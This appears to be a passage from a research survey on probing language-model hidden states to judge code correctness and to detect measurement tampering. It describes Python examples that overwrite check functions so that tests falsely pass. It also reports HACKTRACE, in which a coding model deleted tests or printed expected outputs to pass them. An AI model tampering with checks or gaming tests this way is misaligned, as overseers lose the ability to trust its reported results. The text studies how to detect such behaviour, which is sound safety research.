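For example, a model could be given a program that sets x to 7 and y to 2 and then computes z = x + y, along with a rule that + means subtraction. z is 5 under this rule and 9 under the usual meaning of +. A researcher could train a probe for z on ordinary programs and test which value it outputs on programs where the meaning of + is swapped. Separate probes for the two values, trained on other swapped programs, would show whether the model represents both. If 5 can be decoded from the middle layers but the model still answers 9,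 the model applied the rule but didn't use the result.

The findings above suggest two precautions. First, neither 5 nor 9 should appear in the prompt, or the probe may just be reading a visible number. Second, the researcher should check whether the probe is doing the subtraction itself, since it might be able to compute 5 from the 7 and the 2. Adapting Jin and Rinard's method, the researcher could train a third probe to predict the result under a rule that the prompt never mentions, such as + meaning multiplication, which gives 14. If 14 is as easy to read as 5, the probe is probably doing the arithmetic.

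#### Conventional expectation and human belief

The answer 9 is the result of running the same program under the usual rules, and a computer can produce it without asking anyone, so it is not a belief label even though a hurried reader who forgets the rule will also say 9. A probe that tracks 9 may not be detecting anything about readers, because the model may have just run the program under the usual rules.

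People's beliefs can differ from this conventional result. Someone who has just read that + subtracts may well answer 5. People also make mistakes when every symbol has its usual meaning. In the earlier example `R = 3 + V1++`, an ordinary run gives 5, but a hurried reader may say 6. A probe output of 5 would match both the true and conventional results, while an output of 6 would match the hurried reader's belief.

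To use redefined operators to test for belief, a researcher would have to collect people's answers to the same programs. The most useful programs would be those on which many people give the same wrong answer, and that answer differs from the one the operators' usual meanings would give.

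## Internal representations of whether code is correct

What a program does depends only on its code and input, but whether it is correct also depends on what it was meant to do. The HumanEval task mentioned earlier is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. Counting from position 0, the answer for [3, 5, 7, 4] is 3 + 7 = 10. A program that adds the odd numbers at positions 1 and 3 instead returns 5. That would be correct if the task were to add the odd numbers at odd positions, so a model can represent this mistake only by relating the code to the task description.

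### From test results to a score

Most studies of correctness follow the same steps:

1. Collect several programs for each of many tasks, usually by asking language models to write them.
2. Run each program on the task's tests, and label it correct if it passes all of them and faulty otherwise.
3. Record a hidden state from a model as it writes or reads the program.
4. Train a probe on the hidden states and labels from some of the tasks.
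5. Score the programs for the remaining tasks, and compare the scores with the test results.

Many faulty programs are labeled correct because the tests accept them. The last step needs new tasks because a probe tested on tasks from its training data could do well by learning which tasks the model usually solves.

### Predicting test results from a model's own hidden states

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, built a classifier called OPENIA. They had five open models, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, write ten programs for each task in the benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and DevEval. DevEval's 1,825 tasks come from existing software projects. They recorded the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each answer and trained a small neural network to predict from it whether the program passed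 its tests.

When Bui and colleagues trained OPENIA on 90% of the tasks and tested it on the rest, it correctly classified 73% to 79% of the programs. When they trained it on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, accuracy fell to between 56% and 69%. They attribute part of the drop to differences in prompt wording between the two benchmarks. In a preliminary test, training on a mixture of prompts raised accuracy from 68% to 72%.

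AutoProbe, by Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, learns which hidden states to use. It takes them from several layers at four tokens, namely the first and last tokens of the whole answer and of the code inside it. Each hidden state *h*ᵢ gets the weight

αᵢ = exp(*w* · *h*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*w* · *h*ⱼ)

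where *w* is a vector that AutoProbe learns together with the classifier. With two hidden states for which *w* · *h* is 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. AutoProbe multiplies each hidden state by its weight, combines the results into one vector and classifies that vector.

The table gives the accuracy of both classifiers on HumanEval after training on MBPP. The "same label for all" column gives the accuracy of assigning every program the more common label for that model, calculated from the published counts.

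| Model that wrote the programs | Same label for all | OPENIA | AutoProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 53% | 66% | 63% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 79% | 65% | 71% |
| Code Llama 7B | 61% | 69% | 68% |
| Code Llama 13B | 59% | 64% | 68% |
| Magicoder 7B | 73% | 56% | 69% |
| Code Gemma 7B | 56% | 61% | 65% |

For DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and Magicoder, calling every program correct is more accurate than using either classifier. Even the best single layer and token, which Vu and colleagues chose in hindsight, reached only 77% for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B. These accuracies may understate what the hidden states contain. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B got 63% of its MBPP programs right and 79% of its HumanEval programs, so a classifier could rank the HumanEval programs well but set the threshold between "correct" and "faulty" in the wrong place. This would not affect AUROC, but both papers report accuracy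 and related measures instead.

On DevEval, the two classifiers correctly classified 75% to 87% of the programs. But 75% to 88% of the programs were faulty, depending on the model that wrote them, so labeling every program faulty would have been about as accurate.

Bui and colleagues also tested whether the scores help choose among programs for the same task. They had three models write several candidates and kept the one that OPENIA scored highest. The share of tasks solved rose by four to six percentage points when the training tasks came from the same benchmark, but by only one or two points on HumanEval after training on MBPP.

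The text of the programs contained much more information about their correctness than OPENIA extracted. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, given the task and the code, judged 93% to 97% of the HumanEval programs correctly. The smaller models' hidden states may have lacked this information, or the classifier may have failed to find it.

One MBPP task shows how a classifier can respond to something other than the program. The task is to check whether a number is the difference of two squares. Three models wrote nearly identical functions that check for a *sum* of two squares, so all three functions wrongly reject 3, which is 2² − 1². OPENIA classified Code Llama's version as faulty and the other two as correct. It reads the last token of the answer, which here was part of the closing explanation, and the explanations differed. AutoProbe classified all three as faulty.

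### Comparing correct and failing programs for the same task

Ribeiro, Devanbu, Spiess and Nadi built a direction from pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one failing. For each pair, they subtracted one program's hidden state from the other's. They then subtracted the average difference from each result and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They chose the sign of the direction so that correct programs tended to score higher.

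To test the direction, they gave four models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, four candidate programs for a task. One was the benchmark's reference solution and the other three were failing attempts by other language models. They compared the direction with two more obvious signals. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the program's text, averaged over its length. Stated confidence is the model's answer when asked how correct the program is, either on a seven-step scale or as "True" or "False". The table shows how often each signal picked the correct program, as a range across the four models.

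| Signal | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 5–6% | 21–37% |
| Stated confidence, seven steps | 25–38% | 7–41% |
| Stated confidence, true or false | 24–41% | 7–27% |
| Correctness direction, same benchmark | 50–56% | 41–61% |

Guessing would be right about 25% of the time. BigCodeBench tasks are harder than HumanEval's and use external libraries. On the task about odd numbers at even positions, CodeLlama assigned a higher probability to the faulty program than to the correct one, and its stated confidence was no higher for the correct one, but the direction ranked the correct program higher.

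But the direction could succeed without any information about correctness. In every set of four, the correct program is a reference solution, and language models wrote the three faulty ones. A direction that detects whether a language model wrote the code would therefore pick the correct program every time. The four models evidently respond to some such difference, because on BigCodeBench, selecting by token probability found the reference solution far less often than guessing would. The models thus assigned much higher probability to the faulty programs, which other language models wrote.

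Another experiment in the same paper removes this difference. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the direction was used to rank them. On BigCodeBench, with a direction from the same benchmark, the top-ranked program was correct for 0.8% to 6.8% of tasks, depending on the model. Picking at random did better for all four models (1.6% to 7.6%). On HumanEval, ranking did clearly better than random picking for Qwen (85.1% against 64.5%), slightly better for Mistral, the same for CodeLlama, and worse for OpenCoder (63.6% against 76.9%).

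Directions from a small set of artificial tasks did better, beating random picking for three of the four models on each benchmark. Ribeiro and Devanbu report that few of the differences in this experiment were statistically significant. The evidence for a correctness direction was therefore much weaker when a model wrote all the candidates itself than in the four-way choice.

### Pairs that differ by a single fault

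In August 2026, Ribeiro and colleagues published a follow-up that asks how much such results depend on the method and the data. They tested 576 configurations, formed by combining:

- two ways of building the direction, PCA and difference of means
- two places to read the hidden state, the last token or an average over the program
- three kinds of prompt for building the direction and two for testing it
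- three sources of training pairs
- two benchmarks
- four models

No configuration was best everywhere. With a difference-of-means direction and a prompt that did not mention correctness, averaging over the program's tokens gave 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, while using the last token gave 48% to 54%. On HumanEval, the last token did better, at 65% to 75% compared with 50% to 64% for averaging. The only pattern that held on both benchmarks was that difference of means outperformed PCA.

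PCA subtracts the average before finding a direction, which may explain part of that advantage. Suppose that going from the faulty to the correct program changes the hidden state by (2, 1) in one pair and by (2, −1) in another. The difference-of-means direction is the average change, (2, 0). Subtracting this average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so PCA returns (0, 1), which is at right angles to the change that the pairs share. Shuffling the order of the two programs within each pair before taking their difference would reduce the problem.

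Accuracy also depended on the source of the training pairs. On BigCodeBench, average accuracy in the four-way choice was 52% for directions from the same benchmark, 35% for directions from an extended version of MBPP and 22% for directions from artificial tasks. On HumanEval, the figures were 50%, 43% and 42%.

#### Injecting faults into correct programs

To isolate the fault, Ribeiro and colleagues made each faulty program by changing one thing in a correct one. They used 20 kinds of change, such as deleting a statement or replacing a + b with a − b, x = 5 with x = 6, "and" with "or", or "if x" with "if not x". They ran each altered program on the benchmark's tests and kept only those that failed, which left 27,928 programs for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

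They then built difference-of-means directions from pairs of a correct program and its altered copy. They tested these single-fault directions on new pairs of the same kind and on the four-way choice.

| | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Single-fault direction, new pairs (guessing: 50%) | 83.3% | 71.6% |
| Single-fault direction, choice of four (guessing: 25%) | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| Ordinary direction, choice of four (guessing: 25%) | 56.7% | 52.8% |

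If a direction ranked the correct program above each of three rivals 83.3% of the time, and these comparisons were independent, it would pick the correct program in about 58% (0.833³) of four-way choices. On BigCodeBench, the single-fault direction picked the correct program in 19.6% of them, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

Some of this loss comes from the choice of layer. Ribeiro and colleagues had used the layer that best separated correct programs from their altered copies. When they chose the layer using BigCodeBench's ordinary candidates instead, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 32.9%. The single-fault direction was also worse, because even at the layer that turned out best, it reached only 36.8%, compared with 61.6% for the ordinary direction.

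#### Why the single-fault direction failed on BigCodeBench

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from an altered copy of itself is a different problem from judging an independent attempt. An altered copy differs from a working program in one place, while an independent attempt may use a different algorithm and structure, so a direction that detects small changes may be of little use for judging it.

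The injected faults may also be unlike the mistakes models make. Statement deletion was the most common change on BigCodeBench, at about 31%, and it can leave a variable undefined. A direction that detects damaged-looking code would detect such a program but not a fluent one that solves the wrong problem. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the faults may be unrealistic, but argue that the success on new altered pairs reduces the concern. That success shows the faults leave a consistent trace in the hidden states, but it is weak evidence that they are realistic, because crude faults could leave an even clearer trace.

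Surface features could also explain the gap by inflating the ordinary direction's score. Both its training pairs and the four-way choice compare a reference solution with programs that language models wrote, so the direction can score higher by detecting who wrote the code. The single-fault direction has less opportunity to learn this because an altered copy keeps nearly all of the reference solution's text.

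To check for surface features, Ribeiro and colleagues had a larger Qwen model rewrite the altered programs without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming variables, and reran the tests to confirm that each program still failed in the same way. Adding these rewritten programs to the training pairs hardly changed the results in the four-way choice, which were 19.0% on BigCodeBench and 48.5% on HumanEval. This suggests that surface features had little effect on the single-fault direction, but it does not show how much of the ordinary direction's 56.7% comes from detecting who wrote the code.

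The single-fault direction might have done worse than guessing because it favours code that looks undamaged. Such a direction could favour programs to which models assign high probability, and on BigCodeBench those were usually the faulty ones. On HumanEval, choosing by token probability yielded the reference solution more often, and the single-fault direction also did much better. Adding correct programs written by language models to the four-way choice would test this conjecture.

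The single-fault direction's 47.6% on HumanEval is better evidence of a correctness representation than the ordinary direction's 52.8%, because the single-fault direction had little opportunity to learn who wrote the code. It still picked the correct program almost twice as often as guessing would, with accuracy ranging from 37.8% for CodeLlama to 60.7% for Qwen. Memorisation may have helped, because HumanEval's reference solutions have been public since 2021, and a model that had memorised them might represent any departure from the familiar text.

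### Correctness or task difficulty

A probe can predict whether a program will pass its tests before the model writes it. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Signals in LLM Hidden States*, had Qwen3-4B write one program for each of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. A linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted with an AUROC of 0.931 whether the program would pass.

Harder tasks tend to have longer descriptions, so Di Cicco checked whether the probe was just detecting length. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.754, and more flexible classifiers using only length did no better. The probe still reached 0.911 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every number in the hidden state, so it was not just detecting length.

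This result is better described as a forecast of success than as a representation of a program's correctness. If the model wrote ten programs from the same prompt, five correct and five faulty, all ten would have the same score. Correcting for length also does not remove other signs of difficulty, such as a description that calls for an unusual algorithm. Di Cicco's data include only one program per task, so they cannot separate the program's correctness from the task's difficulty. Campos and colleagues could separate the two by comparing programs for the same problem, and their similar probe did little better than chance.

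Di Cicco's other experiment shows that a misleading direction can look convincing. When a program failed its tests, the model received the program and the error message and tried again. Di Cicco measured how the hidden state at the end of the prompt changed between the two attempts, then subtracted the average change before failed repairs from the average change before successful ones. The resulting vector had a length of 9.76, while none of 1,000 random shufflings of the labels gave a length above 6.58. Directions from two halves of the data agreed well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

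But the prompts for successful and failed repairs also differed in three measurable ways. Once Di Cicco corrected for these, the direction almost disappeared. Shuffling labels shows that a difference between two groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but not which difference the direction reflects.

### Transfer to other benchmarks and languages

A probe that detects correctness itself should also work on new kinds of task and in new programming languages. Campos and colleagues tested this on two newer models, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-20b, with five predictors, including a linear probe, a direction and the probability that the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether a program is correct. Predictors developed on LiveCodeBench's algorithmic puzzles did almost as well on BigCodeBench as predictors developed on BigCodeBench itself, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.66 compared with 0.59 to 0.69.

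Campos and colleagues attribute most of this transfer to recognising problems on which the model tends to fail. Their experiments across Python, C++ and Java support that explanation. On a new language, AUROCs were 0.67 to 0.81 over all programs but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem. For Qwen3-Coder, no probe or direction ranked programs for the same problem better than the model's own probability of "Yes", which had an AUROC of 0.629.

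Other studies appear to show better transfer between languages. Bui and colleagues trained OPENIA on versions of HumanEval in several languages and tested it on one they had left out. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.75, and AutoProbe later reached 0.80. But every version of HumanEval contains the same tasks, so a classifier can learn from the Java programs which tasks DeepSeek Coder usually solves and apply that to the Python programs. Campos and colleagues avoided this by ensuring that no problem in the training data appeared in the test data, even in another language.

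*CodeCircuit* (2026) predicts correctness from attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal features influence one another and its output. It reports weaker transfer between programming languages, with a probe trained on Python reaching an AUROC of 0.62 on Java, and one trained on Java reaching 0.59 on C++ and 0.55 on Python.

### Security faults

Comparing a faulty function with its own repaired version controls for task difficulty, because both versions perform the same task. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) uses this comparison to study vulnerabilities, which are faults an attacker can exploit. For each of five open models, Wiryadi trained one linear probe on pairs of vulnerable and fixed Python functions. Wiryadi then tested the probes on real, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of types that were not in the training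 data.

When the fix changed a single function, the probe gave the vulnerable version the higher vulnerability score in 61% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. It also did better than the model's own preference for "yes" or "no" under every prompt that Wiryadi tried. When asked for a written verdict, the models usually gave the same answer for both versions, even after reasoning step by step. The probe therefore extracted information that the models' answers did not reveal.

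These pairs come closer to disagreement cases than most of the data above. Somebody released the vulnerable function, presumably believing that it was safe enough, so a probe that tracked that person's belief should not rank it below the fix. But a security expert might well spot the fault, so the probe could be tracking what an expert would think. Fixes often add a check, so a probe could also get many pairs right just by scoring functions with fewer checks as more vulnerable. And because the vulnerabilities were public, a model's training data might have included descriptions of some of them.

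The labels also differ from those in AutoProbe's security experiments, in which Vu and colleagues called a program secure if two static analysers, Bandit and CodeQL, found no problem. A static analyser searches code for risky patterns without running it. Its verdict is a measurement label and can be wrong about whether an attack would work. AutoProbe predicted these verdicts with 82% to 91% accuracy, but classifiers given only the program's text reached 75% to 86%. Much of what the analysers detect is therefore visible in the text.

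### The missing human verdicts

None of these studies compares its truth labels with human judgements of the same programs. Bui and colleagues leave human assessment to future work, and the others rely on tests, static analysers or disclosed vulnerabilities. So even a probe that perfectly ranked programs written for the same task might be tracking what a careful reviewer would think of them.

The altered programs that Ribeiro and colleagues made would be a good place to start looking for disagreement cases, where a program is faulty but reviewers believe it is correct. Some of the faults are easy to see, such as a function that returns nothing, but others, such as a limit that is off by one, could easily get past a reviewer. Reviewers could judge a sample of these programs, and the faults that most of them missed would supply the cases. If the single-fault direction still ranked the correct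 program higher in those cases, that would be evidence of truth-tracking, at least for small faults of this kind.

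## Telling a real outcome from a passed check

Reviewers usually look at both a program's text and the results of checks, such as test output or printed values. Those results can be wrong. The measurement label records them and stands in for what an overseer sees. It is easier to collect than a belief label because nobody has to judge anything.

A measurement label can differ from a belief label. Suppose a program prints "all tests passed" because its author has overwritten the function that reports failures. The measurement label is "pass". An overseer who looks only at the printout will believe that the program works, much as the students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues approved faulty programs that passed their tests. A more careful overseer who reads the code and finds the overwritten function will ignore the printout, so their belief label will match the truth even though the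 measurement label does not. A probe that follows the measurement label therefore follows, at most, the beliefs of someone who trusts every check.

### A diamond in a Python list

Roger and colleagues call it *measurement tampering* when an AI system manipulates several measurements so that a result looks good even though the desired outcome did not occur. They built four datasets for testing detection methods. Two consist of code, and one of these turns the diamond thought experiment into Python programs.

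Each program starts with a vault, which is a list containing one Diamond object. Code for a "protector" runs next, followed by code for a "robber". Both can add objects, remove them or replace the functions that other code relies on. The program then prints three measurements: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and the vault's contents as text. The first two checks are positive if the value is 5, which is the diamond's shine and hardness. The third is positive if the text contains the word "Diamond". A simplified program might look like this:

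```
vault = [Diamond()]
# protector
vault.insert(0, HardRock())
max_shine = lambda v: 5
str = lambda v: "[Diamond()]"
# robber
vault.pop()
```

The protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the list. It then replaces the shine function with one that always returns 5, and the text function with one that always mentions a diamond. The robber's `pop()` removes the last item, which is the diamond. All three checks are positive, but the vault contains only a rock, so this is a *fake positive*. If the protector had instead only added a piece of glass at the end of the list, the robber would have taken the glass and left the diamond. All three checks would then be correctly positive, making that program a *real positive*.

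The truth label comes from running the program and checking whether the list contains a Diamond object. This check has hardly any specification to get wrong, so these labels are among the most dependable discussed so far.

#### Trusted and untrusted programs

Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy and 76 hard templates for the actions. Easy actions never make a check pass when the diamond is gone. *Trusted* programs contain only easy actions, so their measurement labels equal their truth labels. *Untrusted* programs mix easy and hard actions, and some of these programs pass the checks even though the diamond is gone. The split simulates oversight by someone who understands simple plans well enough to rule out tampering but cannot follow complicated ones.

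| Training programs | Checks | Diamond | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | all positive | present | 2,500 |
| Trusted | all negative | gone | 2,500 |
| Untrusted, real positives | all positive | present | 8,000 |
| Untrusted, fake positives | all positive | gone | 2,000 |
| Untrusted | all negative | gone | 7,000 |
| Untrusted | mixed | almost always gone | 3,000 |

A detection method may use the program text, the measurement labels and the set each program belongs to, but not the truth labels of untrusted programs. Fake positives make up 10% of the untrusted training programs and 20% of those that pass every check. They make up 40% of the final evaluation data, which makes the results less noisy. The score for each method is its AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones.

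The model is CodeGen, an open model for code. Roger and colleagues used a small version with 350 million parameters and first fine-tuned it to predict each check, and whether all three would be positive, from the program's text without the printed results. It did this well, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.97. They hoped that predicting the checks would require the model to work out whether the diamond was still there, so its hidden states would contain that information.

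A simpler approach would be to ask a large model whether the diamond is there. Roger and colleagues expect this to fail in the cases that matter most. The model is likely to answer with "humans think there is a diamond", since its training data has no examples of that question being answered with superhuman understanding. In a follow-up, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the same team adds that human opinion will very likely be more salient than truth inside models trained on human text or trained to predict checks that are often tampered with. Neither claim comes from an experiment.

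### Training a probe without the true labels

Nearly all the methods train a linear probe on the fine-tuned model's hidden state at the end of the text, where the model predicts whether all three checks will be positive. The methods differ in which programs they use and how they label them.

A probe trained on the trusted programs may learn to predict the checks instead of detecting the diamond. In these programs, all the checks are positive exactly when the diamond is there, so a probe for "all checks will be positive" and a probe for "the diamond is there" both fit perfectly. Christiano and colleagues described the same ambiguity between their two reporters. Fine-tuning makes the problem worse because it teaches the model to represent the checks at the token the probe reads. On another of the four datasets, made of stories about an AI system that may deceive its auditors, a probe trained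 this way scored well below 0.5, so it tended to rank fake positives above real ones.

#### Evidence of tampering

If the shine and hardness checks are positive but the printed text lacks the word "Diamond", something has probably interfered with a check. This gives the researcher examples of tampering without any truth labels:

1. Label the 5,000 trusted programs "consistent".
2. Label the 3,000 untrusted programs with mixed results "inconsistent".
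3. Leave out all other untrusted programs.
4. Train a probe to tell the two groups apart.
5. Apply it to untrusted programs that pass every check, and treat those that look "inconsistent" as probable fakes.

The method works if the hidden states look similar when tampering fools all three checks and when it fools only one or two. It also needs failed attempts that leave traces, so an AI system that tampers only when it is sure to succeed would provide no examples for the second step.

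A *dirtiness* probe instead trains on the programs that pass every check, learning to distinguish the 2,500 trusted ones from the 10,000 untrusted ones. Four in five of the untrusted programs are real positives, so the training labels do not mark tampering. But if the model's activations are more unusual for fake positives than for real ones, the probe will tend to place the fake positives further from the trusted programs.

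#### Removing the measurement direction

Every program that the overseer wants to sort passes all the checks, so information about whether the checks pass cannot help. *Probing after concept erasure* removes that information before training the probe. Roger and colleagues take the average hidden state of the untrusted programs on which all checks are positive and subtract the average for the other untrusted programs. This gives a difference-of-means direction *d* for the measurement label. They scale it to length one and remove each hidden state's component along it:

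n = d / ‖d‖

π(h) = h − ⟨h, n⟩ n

Here ⟨h, n⟩ is the projection of *h* onto *n*. After this step, programs that pass every check have the same average hidden state as programs that fail at least one, so no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess at telling them apart. The researcher then trains a probe on the altered hidden states of the trusted programs.

A two-number example shows how this can help. Suppose the first number in the hidden state is 4 if all checks will be positive and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the diamond is there and 0 otherwise. A fifth of the untrusted programs that pass every check are fake, so the average hidden state for programs in the passing group is (4, 0.8). The average for the other untrusted programs is (0, 0), so *d* is (4, 0.8). The table shows the scores of a difference-of-means probe trained on trusted programs, before and after the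 removal.

| | Hidden state | Score | After removal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real positive | (4, 1) | 17 | (−0.04, 0.19) | 0.04 |
| Fake positive | (4, 0) | 16 | (0.15, −0.77) | −0.15 |
| All checks negative | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Before the removal, the probe mostly tracks whether the checks pass, and it scores the fake positive almost as high as the real one. Afterwards, it scores the fake positive below even the programs that fail every check. The gap between real and fake along the probe's direction grows from 0.24 to 0.98, so the same amount of noise is less likely to hide it.

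Removing *d* also removes much of the information about the diamond, because *d* contains some of it. If none of the untrusted programs were fake, *d* would be (4, 1), the real positives would also move to (0, 0), and the probe would have nothing to learn from. This may be why the method did better than the evidence and dirtiness probes only when fake positives were numerous relative to real ones. The method didn't work when Roger and colleagues removed the direction of a trained classifier for the measurement label instead of the difference of means.

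#### Retraining the model

*Exclusion fine-tuning* trains the model to predict every individual check, but excludes untrusted programs that pass all the checks from training for the overall prediction. This assumes the model has separate clues about the diamond and about tampering. If training never requires a positive overall prediction when there is tampering, the model may base that prediction on the diamond alone.

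This method had an AUROC of 0.89 on the diamond programs. A simpler version, which trained only the overall prediction on the same reduced data, reached 0.90. Roger and colleagues conclude that their account of separate clues probably doesn't explain the result.

### What the diamond scores measure

On the diamond programs, the probe for evidence of tampering scored 0.93 in one analysis and the dirtiness probe scored 0.91. Both methods, along with concept erasure and exclusion fine-tuning, beat the simple baselines. A probe trained on the true labels, which is the natural ceiling, did better than all four. It is unclear how much better, because Roger and colleagues write in their results that no method comes close to the ceiling, but in a summary of the same dataset that four methods do. They take the more pessimistic view in their blog post about the work.

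In practice, an overseer also has to decide which scores are low enough to reject. Without using truth labels, the researchers fitted two bell curves to the scores of programs that passed every check, one for the presumed fakes and one for the rest, and set a threshold meant to let 5% of the fakes through. The threshold let through 3.8% of the fakes with the evidence probe and 3.5% with the dirtiness probe.

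These results do not show that the probes track the diamond, because a probe that responds only to tampering and carries no information about the diamond could score 1.0. Roger and colleagues excluded programs in which the tampering turned out not to matter, for instance because the protector replaced the shine function but the robber took nothing. In these programs the checks are positive and the diamond is there, but at least one check would have been positive without it. They reason that an overseer can use either a diamond detector or a tampering detector to discourage tampering, which is fair for their purpose. Testing for truth-tracking would require putting these programs back. A probe for the diamond should score them as high as other real positives, while a probe for tampering should score them as low as fakes.

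It is also doubtful that the model follows the program's execution closely. In one version of the data, Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols, and many common words, with random letters. The model's AUROCs for predicting checks fell by only 0.01 to 0.02, and the scores for separating real from fake positives stayed similar. A model that relied on its knowledge of Python should have done much worse, so they take this as a hint that the model mostly finds patterns in the templates. The probes also worked about as well on programs containing hard actions absent from training, so the patterns are not specific to single templates. But people wrote all the templates by hand, and the new ones may share a style with the old.

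### When the check is a set of tests

A second code dataset is closer to ordinary software work. Each example contains a problem description, 5 to 10 tests, and a function. The measurements are the test results, and the truth label is whether the function is correct. A fake positive is a wrong function that passes every test, like the `add` function that returns 2*x. Trusted examples are functions of at most four lines, excluding wrong functions that pass some of their tests. The training data contain 113,560 examples. Of the untrusted ones, 40% are real positives and 5% are fake positives.

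The probe trained on true labels scored far higher than every other method here, though its score was still low. None of the other methods clearly beat the simplest baselines, and the evidence probe did worse than they did. The model was CodeGen again, with 2 billion parameters, and it did not predict even the test results well, with AUROCs of 0.77 for single tests and 0.80 for whether all would pass. Roger and colleagues regard this as the main reason for the low scores. If the model cannot predict whether a function will pass a given test, its hidden states probably contain little information about whether the function is correct.

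The data also lack the structure that the evidence probe exploits. In the diamond programs, mixed results are a sign of tampering, but a function that passes four tests and fails a fifth usually just has a bug. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* defines the problem as one where the measurements are sufficient unless somebody tampers with them. Test suites do not meet that condition, since they can miss a fault that nobody tried to hide. A model could also predict each test's result by looking for errors in the lines that the test runs, without representing whether the whole function is correct.

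The truth labels are weaker too. An AI system wrote 38,215 of the problems, while 10,974 came from the benchmarks APPS and MBPP. For the AI-written problems, Roger and colleagues treated GPT-4's programs as the correct solutions and estimated the error rate at below 5%. They also used these programs to compute the expected outputs of AI-written tests, so a wrong GPT-4 program passes every such test, and the dataset records it as a real positive when it is a fake one.

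This error is too small to explain the failure. If 5% of the supposed real positives are fake, the earlier formula for noisy labels gives a perfect probe a measured AUROC of 0.975. The error matters more for interpretation, because a probe that matched these labels perfectly would be tracking what GPT-4 wrote, including its mistakes.

### Training two classifiers to disagree

A later method for the diamond programs needs no measurements on the untrusted set. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, start from the tie between "the diamond is there" and "the checks pass". They don't try to make one classifier choose the right meaning. They train two classifiers that both fit the trusted programs and push them to differ elsewhere:

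1. Train both classifiers on the trusted labels.
2. Among the untrusted programs, find those that the first classifier is most inclined to call negative and the second most inclined to call positive.
3. Train the classifiers to make these opposite predictions more confidently.
4. Repeat, while continuing to train both on the trusted labels.

The researcher has to guess the smallest share of untrusted programs on which the two meanings give different answers. Daniels and colleagues used 10%, which is about the true share of fake positives. If the guess is too high, the method forces the classifiers to disagree about programs where they should agree.

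On the diamond programs, it came within 0.01 of the probe for evidence of tampering. That probe scored 0.985 in Daniels and colleagues' experiment, compared with the 0.95 they cite from the original paper, and 0.961 on the stories, compared with 0.86. They suspect that the gains come from chance differences in how the underlying model was trained, and they warn against comparing the two sets of numbers. If they are right, such differences can move a score by up to 0.1, which is more than the gap between several of the methods.

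The same approach could in principle separate truth from human belief, but the researcher would need at least a few truth labels on cases where the two classifiers disagree to identify the one that tracks truth. The diamond programs don't require these labels because their checks are almost never negative while the diamond is there, so the classifier that outputs "no" in a disagreement must be the one for the diamond. Human reviewers sometimes reject correct programs, so the same inference wouldn't be reliable there.

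### Shortcuts taken by a coding model

Roger and colleagues built tampering into their diamond data by hand. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead recorded shortcuts that a model took while it worked. The model, Qwen3-8B, is open and has 8 billion parameters, and it made 173,561 attempts at programming-contest problems. In each attempt, it writes a solution, gets the result of a visible test file and can revise its work, for up to three rounds. One version of the setting also lets it rewrite the test file, while the other lets it change only the solution. Twelve hidden tests per problem show whether a solution works beyond the visible examples.

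Each attempt has two labels. The *attempt* label is positive if the final files contain a shortcut, such as deleted tests, printed copies of the expected outputs or special treatment of the visible inputs. The *success* label also requires that the visible tests pass and a hidden test fails, so it more closely matches a fake positive. If the model deletes one failing test but another visible test still fails, the attempt label is positive and the success label is negative.

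Jiang and colleagues trained several detectors on the attempt label. Some read the hidden states that the model computes as it writes its last answer. One of these, MultiMax, scores every token with a linear probe on two layers and averages the eight highest scores, so that a short incriminating passage can still stand out in a long program. Another combines 88 simpler linear probes on averaged and last-token hidden states. A third detector uses only 22 features of the final files, such as how many tests have disappeared and whether expected outputs appear in the code. The table gives AUROCs for problems absent from training, comparing only attempts at the same problem.

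| Detector | All | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, 88 combined probes | 0.974 | 0.962 | 0.996 |
| Hidden states, MultiMax | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Features of the final files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Hidden states and files combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

Across all the problems, the difference between MultiMax and the file features is well within the margin of error. The file features do better when the model can edit the tests, because comparing the old and new test files reveals most of the tampering. Hidden states do better when the tests are read-only and the shortcut has to be in the solution. The combined detector's 0.997 therefore depends a good deal on information anyone could get by reading the files.

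#### What the detector responds to

The model was told that its only goal was to make the tests print "ALL PASS", by any means necessary. When the tests were read-only, it was also told that printing the expected outputs directly would count as success. A model that takes a shortcut under these instructions is doing as it was told, so the detector has not learned to recognise deception.

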